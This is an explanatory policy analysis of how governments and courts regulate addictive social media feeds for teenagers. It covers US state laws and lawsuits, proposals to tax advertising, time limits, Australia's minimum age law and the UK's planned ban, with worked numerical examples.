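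Meta is publicly urging its rivals to adopt limits that could cost Meta $5 billion. A company that turns teenagers away after two hours risks sending them to TikTok. When researchers hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, users spent much of the time they saved on other sites. Limits would cost each company less if its rivals had to follow them too, even if none of them sold advertising.

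The arrangement also gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that some critics call this "regulatory capture via litigation". The criticism has some basis, since Meta helped write rules that it now wants the states to impose on others. Still, the rules might help teenagers who lose sleep to TikTok, regardless of who wrote them.

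Alabama's deal with TikTok includes a similar incentive. TikTok will pay the state at least $100 million, and up to $183.8 million more if enough other states settle in time. For comparison, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026) puts the state's settlement with Meta at $117.3 million.

### State laws on "addictive feeds"

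Two states have passed laws that regulate feeds directly. California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both from 2024, bar companies from giving under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both laws define this roughly as a feed of users' posts that a service selects or orders using information about the viewer or the viewer's device. Posts from accounts the viewer has chosen to follow are allowed if the service doesn't use other personal data to rank them.

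This definition depends on what data goes into the ranking, not on what the ranking is for:

| Feed | "Addictive" under these laws? |
|---|---|
| Followed accounts, newest first | No |
| The day's most-liked posts, the same for everyone | No |
| Posts predicted to keep this user watching longest | Yes |
| Posts predicted, from this user's past behaviour, to leave her most satisfied | Yes |

The definition is easy to apply, since a regulator only has to find out whether a feed uses personal data. But a company that replaced viewing time with a careful model of each teenager's long-term satisfaction would still need a parent's consent, while one that showed every teenager the most inflammatory posts of the day would not. The European proposal to ban ranking based "solely" on engagement is closer to the actual complaint but much easier to evade.

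SB 976 also restricts notifications at night and during school hours. By default, platforms must hide like counts from children and limit their use of addictive feeds to one hour a day. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued to stop the law. A federal district court blocked the notification rules in December 2024. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked the rule on like counts as a restriction on the content of speech.

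The Ninth Circuit left in place the rules on addictive feeds in California's SB 976. It reasoned that whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works, so a trade group couldn't resolve that question for all its members. The ruling allowed California to enforce the rules, though Meta, Google and TikTok brought their own challenges that November. For now, SB 976 covers users a company knows are children. From January 2027, companies must take reasonable steps to find out whether users are children.

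New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published a draft in September 2025.

Meta's settlement includes hidden like counts and muted notifications during school hours, which courts had stopped California from imposing by law. AEI reports criticism that some of the terms would fail First Amendment review if a statute required them. Because a company can agree to terms that a legislature couldn't impose, settlements are a powerful tool for the states, but judges may never rule on whether such terms are constitutional.

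U.S. senators introduced the Kids Off Social Media Act in January 2025. It would bar platforms from using personal data to recommend posts to under-17s. The Algorithm Accountability Act, introduced that November, would amend Section 230 to let people sue a large platform if its recommendation system caused injury or death that the company could have foreseen and prevented with reasonable care.

### Is a feed speech?

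Critics of the verdicts argue that claims about a platform's design are really claims about its content. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) argues that an Instagram showing only videos of paint drying would hook nobody, even with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, so the harm must come from the videos. The law professor Eric Goldman, whom Techdirt quotes, calls the line between design and publishing decisions "illusory", because configuring a feed is an editorial decision about how to present other people's posts. Even a small forum has to put posts in some order, so Section 230 would protect very little if any order could be a defective product.

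The judge in the Los Angeles case had let the claims go ahead because they concerned "product design and other non-speech issues". The Ninth Circuit had ruled similarly in 2021, in a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. It let parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash sue, because their claim that the filter encouraged speeding didn't depend on what anyone had posted.

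The paint example shows that a feed needs appealing content to do harm, but it doesn't rule out that design contributes. In the small Netflix experiment, turning autoplay off reduced viewing even though the catalogue stayed the same. Courts can reasonably treat autoplay, night-time notifications and the lack of a stopping point as design, because a company can change them without favouring one post over another.

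Ranking is a harder case because its whole purpose is to choose which posts people see. A plaintiff who says a recommendation system harmed her by showing her 200 dieting videos would find it difficult to describe the harm without mentioning dieting.

The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, gave a different answer in 2024, in a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after trying a choking "challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, and that Section 230 protects a company only from liability for other people's speech. The companies' two defences are in tension, because they describe a feed as other people's speech when they rely on Section 230 and as their own when they rely on the First Amendment. They can fairly answer that a newspaper's letters page is both. If other courts follow the Third Circuit, companies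 will have to rely mainly on the First Amendment to protect their recommendations.

It is unsettled how far the First Amendment protects platforms' recommendation systems. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles a feed according to its own standards about content. The Court did not decide whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A company that wants the stronger protection therefore has an incentive to show that its ranking reflects its own judgement of what is worth seeing. This may be awkward for Facebook, which told its engineers in 2020 to speak only of what users prefer.

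## Does regulating design work better than regulating revenue?

Design rules can cover more services than revenue measures can, because a ban on infinite scroll applies whether a company sells ads, subscriptions or virtual gifts. But these rules don't reduce the company's incentive to seek engagement. A heavy tax on advertising would weaken that incentive on services that rely on ads, and it wouldn't require a judge to decide how a feed may order posts. Such a tax is still only a proposal. Some governments have tried design rules and age limits, and the early results are fairly weak.

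### Taxing advertising

*The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson, proposes a flat 50% tax on a company's digital advertising revenue once it passes $500 million a year. The tax would apply first to revenue from the United States. Subscriptions and other income would be exempt, because the aim is to push companies out of advertising rather than to raise money.

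Acemoglu and Johnson put TikTok's American ad revenue at nearly $10 billion a year. If their 50% tax applied only to revenue above $500 million, TikTok would owe about $4.75 billion. Splitting TikTok into two equal companies would save only $250 million. Under an earlier plan by the economist Paul Romer, which charges nothing on the first $5 billion, the two companies would owe nothing. Romer wants large platforms to break up, while Acemoglu and Johnson think a broken-up Meta would do the same damage if each part still sold ads.

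If a company kept selling ads, the tax would barely change which feed earns the most. In the earlier example of a user who stays longer on a harmful feed, the platform earned 60 cents a day from that feed and 40 cents from a clean one. After a 50% tax, it would earn 30 cents and 20 cents, so the harmful feed would still earn 50% more.

The proposal therefore depends on companies changing how they make money. Acemoglu and Johnson expect them to move towards subscriptions, where they think income depends on lasting quality. But a company would move to whatever paid best after tax. Suppose a video app could earn the following from its average user each month:

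| Source of income | Without the tax | With a 50% tax on ads |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $10 | $5 |
| Subscriptions | $6 | $6 |
| Gifts to livestreamers | $7 | $7 |

The tax would push this app to switch from advertising to gifts, where it makes money by finding people who can't stop spending. A platform that earns 20 cents from ads per hour of someone's attention needs 750 hours to match TikTok's share of a single $300 gift, and after the tax it would need 1,500. Lawmakers could tax gifts and in-game purchases too, but the proposal as written exempts them.

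A switch to subscriptions would also exclude some people who like the service. If the app earned its $6 by charging half its users $12, the other half would lose access, including people who used it happily for 20 minutes a day. The tax would also apply to a lot of advertising mostly unrelated to addictive feeds. Acemoglu and Johnson expected Alphabet to receive 42% of the world's digital ad revenue in 2024, and much of Alphabet's share comes from ads beside Google search results.

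### Targeting limits and versions without ads

Limits on targeted advertising lower the price of each ad, because advertisers pay less when they can't pick out likely buyers. Each minute of viewing then earns less. A platform could make up for a 20% fall in price by showing 25% more ads, or by getting people to stay 25% longer. It could also sell ads by subject, such as ads for diet products beside dieting videos. And it could still use people's clicks to rank their feeds, unless the law restricted that too.

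Apple's privacy settings had a similar effect to a legal limit on targeting, and Meta stayed in advertising even though it expected to lose sales.

A paid version without ads removes the link between a subscriber's hours and the company's income, but only for that subscriber. If everyone gets the same feed, the company will probably design it for the larger group. For example, if a service has 95 users who each bring in $10 a month from ads and five who each pay $12 a month, a change that raises ad viewing by 2% brings in another $19 a month. Even if one of the five subscribers cancelled because of it, the company would still gain $7 a month. YouTube already sells subscriptions alongside ads, and Acemoglu and Johnson call such steps "halfhearted".

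### Stopping points and time limits

Associated Press' *UK to ban social media for under 16s from May* (2026) reports that Brazil introduced a law this year that bars platforms from using infinite scroll and autoplay. How much such a ban helps depends on what replaces the endless feed. In an earlier example based on Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user saw five posts she wanted and then an average of four more that she didn't. Suppose the feed had to stop at regular intervals, and she left at the first stop after she'd had enough:

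| The feed stops | Unwanted posts per visit | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| After every 20 posts | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| After every 5 posts | 1.6 | 3.4 |

With a stop after every five posts, the company would gain little by making its posts harder to resist, because a user would see an average of only 2.4 unwanted posts even if every post hooked her. It would gain more by persuading the regulator to accept a stop after every 20 posts, or by replacing short videos with long ones. The stops also wouldn't change the ranking, so a girl whose feed was full of dieting videos would see five of them and then a stop.

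A daily time limit removes a company's incentive to keep a user past the limit, but gives it more reason to increase what it earns from each minute before then. If a teenager who sees 20 ads an hour has to stop after two hours instead of three, she sees 40 ads instead of 60. The company can get back to 60 by showing her 30 an hour. A service that sells gifts could press her to spend sooner, while one that charges a flat fee would lose nothing unless she cancelled.

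In 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days, and in 2021 it cut this to one hour in the evening, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 7 billion hours of play from before and after the 2019 rule and found no meaningful fall in heavy play. The data didn't record players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a fall among children, and the study doesn't cover the stricter 2021 limit.

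The UK plans a softer limit for 16- and 17-year-olds. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK social media curfew proposed for older teens* that apps would, by default, shut them out from midnight to 6am and turn off infinite scroll and autoplay, but teenagers could change these settings. Defaults do affect behaviour, as Instagram found with hidden like counts. But a platform that loses viewing time at night has an incentive to keep reminding teenagers that they can switch the curfew off, so the rule may need to restrict those reminders too.

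### Australia's minimum age

Australia has gone further by requiring platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The law took effect on 10 December 2025, and eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, considers that it covers ten large platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. An age limit like this removes a company's reason to design for children only if the company actually loses them as users.

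eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares survey answers from 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and about three months afterwards.

| Share of children or parents | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
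| Children who say most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who say those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The number of children with accounts fell by about a fifth, but the number using the platforms fell by only a twentieth. Children can watch YouTube without logging in, for example, or borrow a parent's account. The survey had no comparison group. The children were also a few months older the second time, when more of them would normally have joined, so the law's effect may be slightly larger than these figures suggest.

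Most of the failure seems to lie with the platforms. The most common reason children gave for still having accounts was that the platform hadn't yet asked their age (50.2%). Children also said that it had guessed their age wrongly (18.2%) or that they had listed their age as 16 or over (37.1%). Few needed a workaround such as a VPN, which hides a user's location. Companies had little to gain from strict checks, since each child they let stay was a user their rivals didn't get. The Australian government has accused them of complying slowly to discourage other countries from following, according to CNA's *Australia's social media ban turns one, but most teens are still online* (2026). Three months is also a fairly short time to build age checks for a whole country.

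Some children moved to other services. They used messaging apps and online games more often, and the share using Pinterest, which the restrictions didn't cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Use of the livestreaming site Kick rose from 0.2% to 1.1%, but that is about seven more children in this sample. Children's wellbeing changed little, but this is weak evidence against age limits because most of the children were still using the platforms.

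Fewer people now think that those without social media are missing out, and this change may matter more in the long run. Many students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment used TikTok mainly because others did, and would have paid for everyone to leave together. A tax or an off switch does little for these students, while an effective age limit would take their classmates off the app at the same time. But eSafety found only a modest shift, and it can't yet say whether it will last.

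Later reports disagree about whether enforcement is improving. Reuters' *Australia says strong-arming social media firms is starting to work* (2026) reports that the communications minister, Anika Wells, said in December 2026 that tougher penalties had led companies to lock out more teenagers. Meta says it had removed 1.5 million accounts by the end of November. But AAP's *‘I went from 15 to 53’* (2026) describes a 15-year-old who got back onto Instagram by scanning her mother's ID. It also cites a survey by Hannah Jarman of Deakin University, in which more than nine in ten people aged 12 to 17 reported no change in their use over the first eight months. The survey included 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the law doesn't affect, so it somewhat understates the law's effect.

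### An exemption for safer designs

The UK government intends to ban under-16s from having social media accounts from the end of May 2027, if Parliament approves. Platforms could qualify for an exemption if they remove harmful features such as endless feeds by May, the Associated Press reports. This would give them an incentive to redesign that a simple age limit would not.

Whether a company would redesign its platform or shut out under-16s depends on whom the redesign has to cover. Suppose under-16s account for 10% of a platform's use, and removing the features would cut each person's time by a fifth. If the platform had to remove them only for under-16s, it would lose 2% of its total use by redesigning and 10% by shutting those users out, so it would redesign. If it had to remove them for everyone, it would lose 20% by redesigning, so it would do better to shut out under-16s and keep the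 features for adults.

The exemption would work in much the same way on a subscription service, because it offers access to users, however much revenue they bring in. But it may not cover enough services. Music and messaging apps will stay open to children, and some campaigners worry that the ban will move the problem to games such as Roblox. DSIT (2026), the UK's technology department, plans to block under-16s from harmful functions on other services, including games. Officials have also promised to stop children livestreaming themselves, which would address part of the harm that gifts encourage on TikTok LIVE.

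### Rules about ranking

These measures leave companies to decide what their feeds favour. A regulator could instead require a chronological feed, which reduced use of Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 experiments but showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources. A chronological feed also gives accounts a new incentive to post more often. If someone follows 50 accounts that post once a day and one that posts 20 times a day, the busy account fills 29% of her feed. A company could recover some of the time users no longer spend on its platform by sending more notifications or urging them to follow more accounts.

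Campaigners want duties that deal with the ranking itself. The Molly Rose Foundation, a British campaign group, asks in its *Growing up in the online world Consultation Response* (2026) for limits on recommending harmful content and a duty to promote a variety of content. Amnesty International's Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues for basing feeds on what people say they want and making companies prove that their designs are safe. She sees bans on teenagers as a quick fix that leaves the product unchanged. Under any of these duties, a company that still profits from engagement would look for the most engaging feed the rules allow, so regulators would have to keep checking what people see.

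Trade groups object that detailed rules become outdated. techUK's *Children Online* argues that bans on particular features can't keep up with technology, and prefers risk assessments for each service, overseen by the regulator Ofcom. The worry is reasonable for a list of banned features, since a company can invent a feature that isn't on the list. But the EU already relies on risk assessments, and Dittmer complains that they leave regulators to prove a breach without clear standards.

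Making algorithmic feeds optional avoids some of these problems but relies on users to act. A new Australian law will let people turn off algorithmic feeds from November 2027. Two teenagers told AAP that they would probably leave theirs on, and one mentioned the clothes, recipes and funny videos it finds for her. Any rule that made feeds worse at finding such things would be a real loss for users, including those who have no trouble putting the phone down.

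### Combining a tax with design rules

A fine changes a company's behaviour only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. Australia's first penalty under its age limit was A$364,000, against TikTok, for allegedly withholding documents. The maximum is now A$109.2 million. Meta took in that much revenue in under five hours in 2025, even if an Australian dollar is counted as a US dollar. The UK can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, which for Meta would be about US$20 billion.

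An advertising tax would make a given fine more effective. Take the platform that earns 60 cents a day from a user on a harmful feed and 40 cents on a clean one, and suppose that a design rule adds an average of 15 cents a day in fines for the harmful feed:

| | Harmful feed, after fines | Clean feed |
|---|---|---|
| Design rule only | 45 cents | 40 cents |
| Design rule and a 50% ad tax | 15 cents | 20 cents |

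Neither the tax nor the fines alone would lead the company to clean up its feed, but together they would. Design rules would also cover some services that a tax misses or makes more attractive to run. A livestreaming app that earns its money from gifts would pay no advertising tax, so changing its behavior would take larger fines or a direct limit on what viewers can spend.
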